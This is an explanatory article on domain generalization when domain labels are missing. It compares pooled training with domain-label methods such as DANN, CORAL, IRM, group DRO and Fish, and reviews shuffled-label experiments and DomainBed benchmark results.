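# Domain generalization when the domain partition is unavailable

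## Domains, partitions and why they go missing

Domain generalization is the problem of training a machine-learning model on data from several known sources so that it also works on data from a source not used in training. Suppose a team wants to detect tumours in microscope images of tissue. It trains a classifier on images from five hospitals, each image labelled by a pathologist, and plans to install it in a sixth. The hospitals use different scanners and stains and treat different patients, so the classifier can score well on new images from the first five and still fail in the sixth.

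The survey *Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) lists a public dataset of this kind, with 455,954 images from five hospitals. It also gives an example of how much accuracy can fall on data from a new source. Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to recognise people in one photo collection, Caltech101, where it reached 99.6% accuracy, but it reached only 11.8% on another collection, LabelMe.

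A domain is a probability distribution over inputs and labels, $P_{XY}$, from which part of the data came. In the example, each hospital is a domain, the input $X$ is an image, and the label $Y$ is tumour or no tumour. A domain label is a record of which hospital an image came from. The domain partition is the division of the dataset by these domain labels. Matsuura and Harada (2020), in *Domain Generalization Using a Mixture of Multiple Latent Domains*, write the training set as triples $(x_i, y_i, d_i)$ when the partition is available, where $d_i$ is the domain label, and as pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ when it is not.

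The simplest thing to do with data from five hospitals is to ignore $d_i$. Pooled training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), puts all the images in one pile and looks for the classifier $f$ with the lowest average loss,

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ is a penalty for a wrong prediction. Even here a partition can slip back in. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, average first within each domain and then across domains, so that a small hospital counts as much as a large one. That version of pooling needs the domain labels whenever the hospitals sent different numbers of images.

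Pooling is risky because some predictive features are less dependable than others. An invariant feature has the same relation to the label in every domain, while a spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but has a relation to it that changes between domains. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, give the example of car recognition, where the body of the car is a robust cue and a highway in the background is a spurious one. In the tissue images, abnormal cell nuclei would be invariant. A purple tint would be spurious if the hospital with the most tumour cases also owned the scanner that produces the tint. Minimizing the average loss does not discourage a classifier from using the tint. With a partition, the team could notice that the tint is spurious, because it predicts nothing within any single hospital. Researchers in invariant learning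 call a domain an environment, meaning a subset of the data in which spurious correlations have a different strength than in other subsets.

### Origin and goal

The problem dates from 2011, when Blanchard, Lee and Scott tried to automate a step in blood diagnostics in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*. A flow cytometer measures the physical and chemical properties of individual cells in a patient's blood. Before a pathologist can use the measurements to diagnose a disease such as leukaemia, someone has to separate the lymphocytes from the other cells by drawing lines and polygons on a series of scatter plots. The distribution of cells differs somewhat from patient to patient, so each patient is a domain. The laboratory already has cells from earlier patients that an expert has sorted. Blanchard, Lee and Scott trained on ten patients and tested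 on 25 others.

Their predictor, $f(P_X, x)$, takes a cell $x$ and the new patient's whole unlabelled sample, which stands in for the distribution $P_X$ of that patient's cells. It misclassified 2.29% of test cells, against 2.32% for pooling, so pooling was already hard to beat in the field's first experiment. Most later researchers dropped the extra argument and looked for a single $f(x)$ to use everywhere. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the image datasets that came to dominate the field, because in most of these datasets one good classifier works for all the domains.

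Let $R_D(f)$ be the error rate of a predictor $f$ on domain $D$. Working well on new domains can mean having a low average error over the domains that might turn up, $\mathbb{E}_{D}[R_D(f)]$, or a low worst-case error, $\max_D R_D(f)$. The average requires an assumption about which domains might turn up. In *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) assume that the training domains and the new one are independent draws from one distribution over distributions. For example, a hospital is drawn at random, and then patients are drawn from that hospital's distribution.

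In the error bound of the 2011 paper, part of the gap between training error and error on new domains shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of domains, however many examples each domain has. The tissue classifier has several hundred thousand training images, but they come from five hospitals, so $N$ is only 5.

Domain adaptation is a neighbouring problem in which the developers have data from the target domain. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) distinguishes the two by their training sets, which include unlabelled inputs from the test domain in unsupervised domain adaptation and no data from that domain in domain generalization. For the tissue classifier, adaptation would mean getting a batch of undiagnosed images from the sixth hospital before training ends. The 2011 formulation is somewhere between the two, since its predictor uses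 the new patient's unlabelled cells, but only after training.

### What can change between domains

Under subpopulation shift, the training data contain every kind of case, and only the proportions change. Cases are usually divided into groups, each made up of the examples that share one class and one domain or attribute, such as landbirds photographed over water. If such pictures are rare in training and common in use, a classifier that relies on the background will fail on them even if its average training accuracy is high. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

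Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule from input to label stays the same. For example, the sixth hospital's scanner might produce blurrier images, but a pathologist would give the same slide the same diagnosis.

Posterior drift is a change in the probability of the label given the input. Zhu and colleagues give an example from a sentiment dataset, in which five annotators rated the sentence "Old people's appearance contains so much lived life." Two called it very positive, two somewhat positive and one very negative. If each annotator is a domain, no function of the sentence alone can agree with all of them.

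Real cases mix these shifts. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an American online retailer that predicted which new customers would not come back. Between the training period and the period of use, the company ran its first "buy one, get two free" campaign. The campaign brought in different customers (covariate shift). It also changed how email discounts related to customer retention (posterior drift, which the paper calls concept shift). Large discounts had been associated with customers leaving, but afterwards they were associated with customers staying. A neural network's score, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking, fell from 0.729 to 0.676.

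Which shift is present decides whether domain information has any value at prediction time. Zhu and colleagues compare the lowest error that any classifier can reach from the input alone, $R^*_{\text{pool}}$, with the lowest error it can reach when it also receives metadata about the domain, $R^*_{\text{DI}}$. If one function of the input is the best classifier in every domain, the two are equal. Under posterior drift they prove that

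$$R^*_{\text{pool}} - R^*_{\text{DI}} \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{2}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in probability between the most likely label and the runner-up, given the input and metadata, and $\epsilon$ is the probability that two random draws of metadata for the same input give different most likely labels. If $\gamma$ is at least 0.4 and $\epsilon$ is 0.3, ignoring the domain lowers accuracy by at least six percentage points, and a bigger model or more data will not recover the loss.

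### The datasets that recur

Eight image datasets turn up again and again in this literature. The sizes in the table come from Zhou and colleagues.

| Dataset | Contents | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9,991 images, seven classes such as dog, guitar and house | Style: photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch |
| VLCS | 10,729 photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people | Which of four older photo collections the picture comes from |
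| OfficeHome | 15,588 images of everyday objects | Style: art, clipart, product shot, real photo |
| TerraIncognita | 24,788 wildlife pictures from automatic cameras | The camera's location (four of them) |
| DomainNet | 586,575 images | Six styles, from clipart and infographics to quick drawings |
| Waterbirds | Composite pictures of landbirds and waterbirds | Background of land or water, which usually matches the bird |
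| CelebA | Photographs of celebrities; the usual task is to tell blond hair from other hair | Gender, which correlates with hair colour in the data |
| Colored MNIST | Handwritten digits in artificial colours | How strongly, and in which direction, colour goes with the label |

Datasets with natural domains are usually tested by leaving one domain out, for example by training on photos, paintings and cartoons and measuring accuracy on sketches. Waterbirds and CelebA test subpopulation shift, with groups in place of new domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in Colored MNIST the domain changes both the images and the true rule from image to label, whereas in the other datasets of their collection it probably changes only the images. Some Colored MNIST digits were deliberately given the wrong label, so that colour carries information that shape does not.

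In all eight, somebody knows the partition. To study its absence, an experimenter hides it from the training algorithm. This makes the result convenient to check, but it also makes it easy to peek at the partition.

### How a partition goes missing

The standard formulation of domain generalization assumes that the partition is known. *Projection Pursuit CPCANet for Domain Generalization* (July 2026) still starts with $K$ source domains and every example already assigned to one of them. Outside the benchmarks, this assignment can fail in several ways.

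Someone may have deliberately deleted the record of which domain each example came from. In *Adaptive Methods for Aggregated Domain Generalization*, Thomas, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) consider images from many people's phones, where the straightforward way to protect the contributors is to delete the source of each image and merge everything. They call this the aggregated setting. The developers still know that the data came from several sources, but not which image came from which. Thomas and colleagues propose using an algorithm to group the images into pseudo-domains, which take the place of the deleted record. This conflicts somewhat with the aim of protecting contributors, because to the extent that the algorithm recovers the sources from the images, it recovers what the deletion was supposed to hide.

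In other cases nobody ever recorded the domains. Matsuura and Harada, who introduced the problem under the name of latent domains, give the example of an image search for "dog", which returns close-ups of faces, dogs out in nature, and drawings. Labeling each picture by hand would take time and money, and it is not obvious where one domain stops and the next begins, or how many there are.

A record can also exist and be wrong. If hospital 2 sends its slides to hospital 4 for scanning, an archive that files them under hospital 2 identifies the patients' hospital correctly but not the scanner. A partition can also be accurate but divide the data in an unhelpful way. Li, Gholamzadeh Khoee and Yu (2025), in *Latent Domain Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, found that average accuracy on OfficeHome fell from 85.13% to 84.53% when they trained with human-made domains instead of domains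 found by an algorithm. They suggest that human-defined domains can mislead a model. That may be true, but the gap is 0.6 points in an average over three runs, and the accuracy of their own method varied by about 0.3 points. Matsuura and Harada report an effect in the same direction. Both teams were promoting methods that find domains automatically, so this evidence is tentative.

Some variation has no natural boundaries. Li and colleagues mention driving scenes whose weather is neither quite "sunny" nor quite "cloudy". Time is the most common example. Duan and colleagues suggest dividing one company's customer history into periods and treating each as a domain, which is sensible if a policy change marks where to divide it but otherwise fairly arbitrary. Dividing by quarter or by year would give different partitions of the same customers, and neither would be the correct one.

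Finally, there may be only one source domain. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) starts from one labelled source domain and several unseen targets, and proposes generating images in other styles. Some researchers instead look for hidden sub-domains within the single source dataset. *Granular Ball Guided Stable Latent Domain Discovery for Domain-General Crowd Counting* (2026) describes such attempts in crowd counting, the task of estimating how many people are in a picture.

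This last case is worse than the others. When images from five hospitals are merged and anonymised, the differences between the hospitals remain in the images, and only the record of which image came from which hospital is lost. A team with images from one hospital never collected those differences, so no algorithm can recover them from its data. However, Zhou and colleagues note that single-source methods need no domain labels, so developers can also apply them unchanged to merged data.

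### Three uses of a partition

A developer can use a partition when training the model, choosing between candidate models, and making predictions. Published methods differ in which of these steps omit the partition, and "without domain labels" in an abstract often refers only to training.

During training, many methods use domain labels to compute a penalty in the objective. The penalty is large when the model's features or errors differ between domains, so computing it requires knowing which examples belong to the same domain. Thomas and colleagues note that nobody can construct this penalty from merged data without domain information.

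Model selection is easier to overlook. Every method has settings that someone must choose, such as the learning rate, the weight of a penalty or when to stop training. Accuracy in the new hospital, the obvious basis for choosing them, is unavailable. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz distinguish three procedures for making the choice.

- Hold back some images from each training hospital, merge them, and keep the model that does best on the merged set. This hardly needs a partition, since a random split of the pooled data gives nearly the same thing.
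- Leave out one hospital at a time, train on the rest, and keep the settings with the best average accuracy on the hospital left out. This imitates the real task much more closely, and it is impossible without a partition.
- Choose by accuracy on labelled images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle, allow each algorithm 20 looks, and do not consider it a valid way to run a benchmark.

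The results of a method that trains on bare pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ can therefore still depend on domain labels, if researchers used them to choose its settings. Matsuura and Harada avoid this by choosing their model on a held-out 10% of the source images for PACS and 30% for VLCS, with no domain labels. Li and colleagues also state that they chose their number of pseudo-domains without using the true domains. They chose three, which is also the number of source domains left in each of their four benchmarks when one is held out for testing. This may well be a coincidence, but a team with unsorted images would not know the number of source domains and so could not make the comparison.

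At prediction time, domain information is information about where the current input comes from. The 2011 predictor needs a batch of cells that all belong to the same patient. Zhu and colleagues give the model a description of the domain along with the input, and the benefit varies greatly between datasets. On PACS, with a large pretrained image model, accuracy is 98.6% with or without the description. On Amazon reviews, where the model also receives other reviews by the same person, accuracy rises from 72.2% to 73.4%. On the sentiment data whose annotators disagree, an annotator's profile (age, region of upbringing and so on) raises it from 49.1% to 90.5%. Their theory predicts this ordering of the gains. The size of the last gain is surprising, though, because an earlier method with access to the same kind of metadata reached only 54.2% in their tests. A replication would be useful.

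This use does not require the training record to have survived. Whoever installs the classifier in the sixth hospital knows that every image there comes from that hospital, even if the archive has lost the origins of the training images. When the classifier runs on a website that accepts uploads from anywhere, nobody knows which source each new image comes from.

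## What training objectives do with domain labels, and without them

Most methods that use domain labels during training start from the average loss of pooled training. They either add a term that depends on the domains or change how much each domain counts. Let there be $K$ training domains, and let $R_d(f)$ be the average loss (the risk) of the model $f$ on the training examples with domain label $d$. The model has two parts, $f = w \circ \phi$. The network $\phi$ turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and the classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction. With domains of equal size, the pooled loss is

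$$R(f) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{d=1}^{K} R_d(f).$$

The index $d$ does not affect the value of $R(f)$, which stays the same if two hospitals swap ten images each. Such a swap changes the values of the objectives below.

### Where the domain index enters

Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN), which Ganin and colleagues published in 2016, have an extra classifier $c$, the discriminator, that predicts the domain label from the features:

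$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\;\max_{c}\;\; R(w\circ\phi)\;-\;\lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{CE}\big(c(\phi(x_i)),\,d_i\big).$$

The discriminator $c$ is trained to predict the domain index $d_i$. Its loss, the cross-entropy CE, is low when $c$ gives a high probability to the correct hospital, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra term. Training improves the discriminator while changing $\phi$ to make the discriminator worse. If this works, the features contain no information about the hospital. Zhou and colleagues describe a way to do both in one update, using a layer that flips the sign of the gradient as it passes back from the discriminator to $\phi$.

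CORAL (correlation alignment), by Sun and Saenko, compares feature statistics directly. Let $C_d$ be the covariance matrix of the features in domain $d$, which records how strongly each pair of features varies together. The objective is

$$R(f)\;+\;\lambda\,\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{d<d'}\big\lVert C_d - C_{d'}\big\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where the squared norm adds up the squared differences between matching entries of the two matrices. Versions for domain generalization usually match the average features as well.

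Invariant risk minimization (IRM), by Arjovsky and colleagues (2019), has a different aim. The features may be distributed differently in each hospital, but the best classifier on top of them must be the same everywhere. Checking this exactly would mean solving a separate training problem for every domain at every step. The practical version, IRMv1, lets $\phi$ output the final score, multiplies the score by a number $w$ fixed at 1, and penalizes any domain whose loss would change if $w$ moved:

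$$\sum_{d=1}^{K}\left[R_d(\phi)\;+\;\lambda\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}R_d(w\cdot\phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right].$$

If the derivative is nonzero for a hospital, scaling all the scores up or down would lower the loss there, so the shared classifier is not the best one for that hospital.

V-REx (variance risk extrapolation, by Krueger and colleagues) and group DRO (distributionally robust optimization, by Sagawa and colleagues) use only the $K$ risks. V-REx penalizes their variance, and group DRO minimizes the largest:

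$$R(f)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f),\dots,R_K(f)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_f\,\max_{d}\,R_d(f).$$

Both objectives need some training error. If a large network fits every training example, all the risks are close to zero, and so are their variance and maximum. Sagawa and colleagues needed strong regularization, which limits how closely the network fits the training data, to prevent this.

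MLDG (meta-learning for domain generalization) rehearses the real task. At each step it sets aside some of the training domains. Let $A(\theta)$ be the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on the remaining domains, and $B(\theta)$ its loss on the domains set aside. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\; A(\theta)+\beta\,B\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla A(\theta)\big).$$

The second term is the loss on the absent hospitals after a gradient step of size $\alpha$ that used only the others. The domain index decides which images go into $A$ and which into $B$. For small $\alpha$ the objective is approximately

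$$A(\theta)+\beta B(\theta)-\alpha\beta\,\nabla A(\theta)\cdot\nabla B(\theta).$$

As *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) notes, MLDG in effect maximizes the inner product of the loss gradients on two sets of domains. The inner product is positive when a small gradient step that lowers the loss on one set also lowers it on the other.

Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, put this inner product into the objective openly. With $g_d=\nabla R_d$, they minimize

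$$R(f)-\gamma\,\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{d<d'} g_d\cdot g_{d'} .$$

Directly differentiating the inner product between gradients from different domains requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation, so Fish uses an approximation. It copies the model, trains the copy with one gradient step on a small batch from each domain in random order, and then moves the original model part of the way towards the copy. When the steps are small, most of this update is an ordinary step of pooled training. The rest provably points in nearly the direction that increases the inner product fastest.

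A small artificial dataset with four yes-or-no features illustrates the effect. One feature has the same relation to the label in every domain, and a model that relies on it alone is right 93% of the time. Each domain also has a private feature, which occurs only in that domain's positive examples. Pooled training puts most of the weight on the private features of the two training domains. The resulting model reaches 97% accuracy in training but 57% on a third domain, where those features are missing. With the gradient term, accuracy is 93% on both the training domains and the third domain.

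### When all the data form one domain

Setting $K=1$ reduces most of these objectives to pooled training. The DANN discriminator has only one class to predict, so its loss is zero for any features and it contributes no gradient. CORAL and gradient matching have no pairs of domains to compare. Fish takes a single step on a pooled batch, which is ordinary training with a smaller step size.

For the two methods that use only the risks, take a model with risk 0.1 in one hospital and 0.5 in another of the same size. The average is 0.3, the V-REx variance is

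$$\tfrac12\big[(0.1-0.3)^2+(0.5-0.3)^2\big]=0.04,$$

and the group DRO loss is 0.5. After the hospitals merge, the only risk left is 0.3, so the variance is 0 and the group DRO loss is 0.3. A second model with risk 0.3 in both hospitals would have the same two values after the merger. With the partition, both objectives prefer the second model (V-REx for any positive $\beta$). Without it, they cannot tell the models apart.

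Group DRO is a partial exception. Sagawa and colleagues defined it for groups that combine a class with a background, such as landbirds over water. If only the background labels are missing, the method can still treat each class as a group and minimize the loss of the worst class. This may help when one class is rare, but low loss on landbirds over land can still hide high loss on landbirds over water in the class average.

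IRMv1 takes a little more work, because its penalty does not compare domains with each other and so does not drop out of the formula when $K=1$. Suppose that the label is $+1$ for tumour and $-1$ for healthy tissue, that the loss is the squared error, and that a model can use one of two features, each also $+1$ or $-1$. The purple tint agrees with the diagnosis in 90% of images from one hospital and 70% from the other. Abnormal nuclei agree with it in 75% of images from both. For a score of $a$ times the feature, the derivative in the penalty is

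$$2a\,(a-\rho_d),$$

where $\rho_d$ is the average product of feature and label in hospital $d$. For the tint, $\rho_d$ is 0.8 and 0.4, the best pooled value of $a$ is 0.6, and the derivatives are $-0.24$ and $+0.24$. The penalty is therefore positive. For the nuclei, $\rho_d$ is 0.5 in both hospitals, the best $a$ is 0.5, and both derivatives are zero. With a large enough $\lambda$, IRMv1 selects the nuclei even though their average loss is higher (0.75 against 0.64).

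Merging the hospitals into one domain makes the tint's two derivatives cancel. Its penalty is then zero, like that of the nuclei, and IRMv1 selects the tint at every value of $\lambda$. The same happens with any features, as long as the model can rescale its own scores. No rescaling lowers the loss at a pooled optimum, so the derivative is zero there, and a model that minimizes the pooled loss also minimizes the penalty.

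A penalty can fail in this way even with correct domain labels. Shi and colleagues give the example of IGA, which penalizes the variance of gradients across domains. If the pooled solution is optimal in every training domain, its gradients are all zero, and so is their variance. IGA then returns the pooled solution, which may still fail in a new domain.

MLDG cannot run on one domain because it would have no second domain to hold out. A developer could instead split the pooled images at random. $A$ and $B$ are then two estimates of the same loss $R$, and the objective becomes $R(\theta)+\beta R(\theta-\alpha\nabla R(\theta))$. At a minimum of $R$ the gradient is zero, so the trial step leaves $\theta$ unchanged. Both terms are then as low as they can be, and pooled training would have found the same solution.

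### When the labels are random

Random labels leave the number of domains unchanged, so every objective can still be computed. But each artificial domain is a random sample of the same mixture, so any difference between two of them is sampling noise. In the example with risks of 0.1 and 0.5, both artificial hospitals have a risk of about 0.3. If the risk is an error rate and each hospital has 100 images, the V-REx variance averages about 0.001 instead of 0.04, and the group DRO loss averages about 0.33 instead of 0.5.

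The noise is larger in practice, because training computes these quantities on small batches. With eight images per domain, the V-REx variance averages about 0.013, a third of the value that the real difference between the hospitals produced. This noise mostly pushes the model in no useful direction. In CORAL, for example, the expected noise grows with the spread of the features, so a network can reduce the penalty by shrinking all its features.

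When DANN is trained with shuffled labels for $K$ equal-sized domains, its discriminator can't achieve a lower loss on new images than $\log K$, the loss of a uniform guess, whatever $\phi$ is. A large discriminator may still memorize the training images' labels. The reversed gradient would then remove features that identify individual images, some of which may be useful for the diagnosis.

Shuffling also makes spurious features look stable. In the artificial dataset of Shi and colleagues, each private feature originally occurs in only one of the two training domains. After a random regrouping, each occurs equally often in both groups and has the same relation to the label in both. The gradients of the two groups then agree, so the gradient term does not favor the feature that works in every domain.

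### Two experiments with shuffled labels

Shi and colleagues tested how much Fish depends on real domains by replacing them with random groups of examples and keeping the algorithm the same. The random groups did worse than the real domains on every dataset tested. This rules out the explanation that Fish does well only because copying the model and taking several small steps is a better way to train. The experiment does not show whether random groups do worse than pooled training. Zhou and colleagues recommend it to anyone who proposes a method that uses domain labels. It takes few resources and should be more common.

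Hong and Liu (2025), in *Rethinking domain generalization in medical image segmentation*, shuffled the domain labels for two methods that use them for more than adding a penalty. Segmentation means marking which pixels of an image belong to an organ or structure. One task was to mark the optic disc and the optic cup, a depression inside the disc, in photographs of the back of the eye (fundus images) from four centres, with 789 training and 271 test images. The other was to mark the prostate in magnetic resonance scans from five centres, with 82 training and 22 test cases. They left out one centre at a time for testing.

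The methods were DoFE (domain-oriented feature embedding) and CDDSA, which separates an image's anatomical content from its style. DoFE builds up knowledge about each source centre and uses it to enrich the features of a new image. CDDSA describes each image's style with a short code and uses a contrastive loss to pull codes from the same centre together and push codes from different centres apart. Hong and Liu pooled all the training images and reassigned the centre labels at random, keeping each centre the same size. They then retrained both methods.

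The table gives averages over the centres. The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted and the true region, where 100 is a perfect match. The boundary error is the average distance between the two outlines, in pixels.

| Method | Fundus, Dice | Fundus, boundary error | Prostate, Dice | Prostate, boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 80.81 | 4.52 | 82.92 | 3.69 |
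| DoFE, true labels | 83.91 | 3.45 | 84.79 | 2.87 |
| DoFE, shuffled labels | 83.26 | 3.85 | 83.00 | 4.21 |
| CDDSA, true labels | 82.84 | 3.65 | 83.50 | 4.24 |
| CDDSA, shuffled labels | 80.80 | 4.25 | 80.59 | 5.04 |
| UniDDG, no labels | 84.43 | 3.89 | 86.96 | 2.90 |

Hong and Liu conclude that both methods rely heavily on domain labels. That seems right for CDDSA, but the fundus results for DoFE do not support it. Without correct labels, DoFE lost 0.65 points of its 3.10-point advantage over pooled training, so about four fifths of the advantage did not depend on them. Its optic disc score rose from 83.20 to 83.60. On the prostate scans, however, DoFE lost nearly all of its Dice advantage, and its boundary error became worse than that of pooled training.

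CDDSA with shuffled labels matched pooled training on the fundus images and scored 2.3 points below it on the prostate scans. Hong and Liu trained each configuration only once, and there were only 22 prostate cases, so differences of a point or less may be noise. The drop in CDDSA is less likely to be noise, since it appears in both tasks and on both measures.

The true labels were also an imperfect partition. Hong and Liu found that images from the same centre differed from each other about as much as images from different centres, and one of the prostate centres used scanners of two field strengths. How much shuffling the labels hurts performance depends on how good the original labels were, and here they may have been mediocre.

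### Why wrong labels can be worse than no labels

The difference between DANN and CDDSA under random labels comes from what each requires of the features. DANN penalizes features that reveal the domain label. Random labels are unrelated to the images, so ordinary features satisfy this requirement already and training proceeds much as if the data were pooled. CDDSA requires the style codes to reveal the label. A typical contrastive loss for an image $i$ with style code $s_i$ is

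$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(s_i,s_p)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j\neq i}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(s_i,s_j)/\tau\big)},$$

where $p$ is another image with the same domain label, sim measures how similar two codes are, and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is low only if $s_i$ is closer to $s_p$ than to the codes from other domains. When the labels are random, two images with the same label are no more alike than any other two, and the network can lower the loss only by memorizing which image belongs where. Hong and Liu also blame the contrastive loss for CDDSA's larger drop.

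DoFE is somewhere in between. With shuffled labels, the knowledge it stores for each false centre is close to the average over all centres. Adding an average to the features probably does little harm, which would explain why DoFE still had a higher Dice score than pooled training.

Random errors in domain labels are in some ways the mildest kind, because they carry no information. Suppose an archive has lost the hospital names, and a clerk fills the empty field with the ward that ordered the slide, either oncology or general medicine. Most tumour samples then have one domain label and most healthy samples the other. DANN would remove the features that distinguish the two wards, which are largely the features that distinguish tumour from healthy tissue. Group DRO would do little damage with the same labels, since it would roughly minimize the loss of whichever class has the higher loss.

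Alignment can do harm even when every domain label is correct. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of images, and tumours appear in 50% of the images from one and 10% from the other. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both, any classifier that uses them flags the same share $p$ of images at each hospital. Its error rates are then at least $|p-0.5|$ and $|p-0.1|$, which add up to at least 0.4, so its average error is at least 20%. Shuffling the domain labels would probably improve the model, because the alignment penalty would then have almost no effect.

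Zhou and colleagues explain that aligning the overall distribution of inputs is valid only if the input causes the label, because only then does the rule from input to label stay the same when the inputs change. In the tissue images, the causal order is reversed because the disease changes how the cells look. Some methods therefore align the features separately within each class. This removes the problem of unequal tumour rates, but not that of wrong labels, as long as the appearance of each class does not depend on how common it is.

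### Treating each image as its own domain

Hong and Liu's alternative makes every image its own domain, the opposite extreme from pooling. The objectives above would still not work. A covariance matrix is not meaningful for a domain with one image. In the example with a pooled error rate of 0.3, the V-REx variance would be $0.3\times0.7=0.21$ for every model with that error rate, however its errors were distributed between the hospitals. Group DRO would minimize the loss on the hardest image, which is quite likely to be mislabelled.

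Their method, UniDDG, avoids these problems because it never computes a statistic over a domain. A content encoder turns each image into a map of its anatomy, and a style encoder turns it into a code of 48 numbers. Each batch contains eight images drawn from all the centres together, and UniDDG randomly shuffles their style codes. A decoder then renders each anatomy in another image's style, and both encoders process the new image. The training loss is low if the new image gives the same anatomy and segmentation as the original, and the same style code as the image that supplied the style. UniDDG also renders anatomies in random styles. After training, only the content encoder and the segmentation network are used.

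UniDDG has the highest Dice scores in the table and needs no centre labels for training. It is less clear how much of its performance comes from treating images as domains. One component, which doesn't depend on how domains are defined, trains the decoder to reproduce the area around the organ especially accurately. Without this component, the fundus score falls from 84.43 to 82.10, below DoFE with shuffled labels.

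Hong and Liu also built a version of UniDDG that groups style codes by centre. It scored 83.61 on the fundus images and 86.02 on the prostate scans, 0.8 and 0.9 points below the original. This version also has a contrastive loss like CDDSA's, so the two versions differ in more than the grouping, as Hong and Liu acknowledge.

They chose the loss weights on held-out images from the source centres, excluding the target centre. But they used the same weights for every test, and each centre is a source in every test except its own. So the weights seem unlikely to have been independent of all the test centres.

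## How much domain labels add in measured accuracy

In Hong and Liu's two segmentation tasks, the methods given correct centre labels scored 0.6 to 3.1 Dice points above pooled training. In much larger comparisons on image classification, the best method that uses domain labels gains about one point on average, and most of the others gain nothing. On a few datasets, however, the gain is twenty points or more, so the average is a poor guide to how much accuracy a team would lose without its domain labels.

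### The DomainBed study

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a software package that runs domain generalization methods under identical conditions. Earlier papers had used different datasets, networks and selection procedures, and some did not describe how they chose their settings. The first release, in July 2020, compared pooled training with eight other methods on seven datasets.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each domain of each dataset in turn and trained on the rest. For each method, they chose from 20 random combinations of settings. They repeated the entire study three times with new random choices so that their error estimates would include luck in the search for settings. In total, they trained 45,900 networks. Except on two datasets of handwritten digits, all methods used the same network (ResNet-50) and the same random crops, flips and colour changes.

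The table shows percent accuracy on hidden domains for the five datasets of natural images and drawings. The settings were chosen using held-out images from the training domains.

| Method | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 | 47.2 | 41.2 |
| CORAL | 77.7 | 86.0 | 68.6 | 46.4 | 41.8 |
| MLDG | 77.1 | 84.8 | 68.2 | 46.1 | 41.8 |
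| DANN | 78.7 | 84.6 | 65.4 | 48.4 | 38.4 |
| IRM | 78.1 | 84.4 | 66.6 | 47.9 | 35.7 |
| Group DRO | 77.2 | 84.1 | 66.9 | 47.0 | 33.7 |

CORAL averaged 67.2% accuracy over all seven datasets, and pooled training averaged 67.0%. Six of the eight other methods averaged less than pooled training. No method beat the pooled average by more than one point under any of the three selection procedures.

Group DRO did worst on DomainNet, where it lost 7.5 points. One of DomainNet's six styles is quick drawings, which are very hard to classify. Group DRO minimizes the largest domain loss, so it probably spends much of its training on these drawings, at the expense of the other styles.

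Pooled training also beat the best results Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in earlier papers, by 1.2 points on PACS, 1.5 on VLCS and 2.0 on OfficeHome. They suspect that the larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning were responsible, none of which requires domain labels. A new method compared with a weaker pooled baseline could easily have shown gains that better ordinary training would also have produced.

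Domain labels can be expected to help most on Colored MNIST, because the relation between colour and class reverses in one of its three domains. With settings chosen on the training domains, all nine methods scored about 52%. With settings chosen on the held-out domain, IRM, which uses domain labels, reached 70.2%, compared with 58.5% for pooled training. The labels therefore added nearly 12 points, but only when labelled data from the held-out domain was available for choosing settings.

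The DomainBed figures later changed somewhat. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reproduces results from DomainBed's official repository for every dataset except DomainNet, averaging 71.8% for CORAL and 70.9% for pooled training. On VLCS, PACS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita alone, CORAL's average advantage is 1.4 points, compared with 0.2 in the first release. Its gain on OfficeHome is 2.2 points with standard errors of 0.3, which is hard to dismiss as noise. The claim that nothing beats pooled training is therefore fair for the typical method but slightly understates CORAL's performance.

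### Since DomainBed

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, still found no clear evidence that these algorithms outperform pooled training on standard benchmarks. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, agree about alignment, invariant prediction and data augmentation, but say that ensemble methods such as SWAD beat pooled training by a large margin. SWAD averages a network's weights from different points in a single training run, which requires no domain labels.

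Better tuning has also raised the baseline. Zhu and colleagues quote a 2025 paper by Teterwak and colleagues reporting that ERM++, an improved version of pooled training, outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed. If that is right, a team without a domain partition could have had the best known results on this benchmark in 2025.

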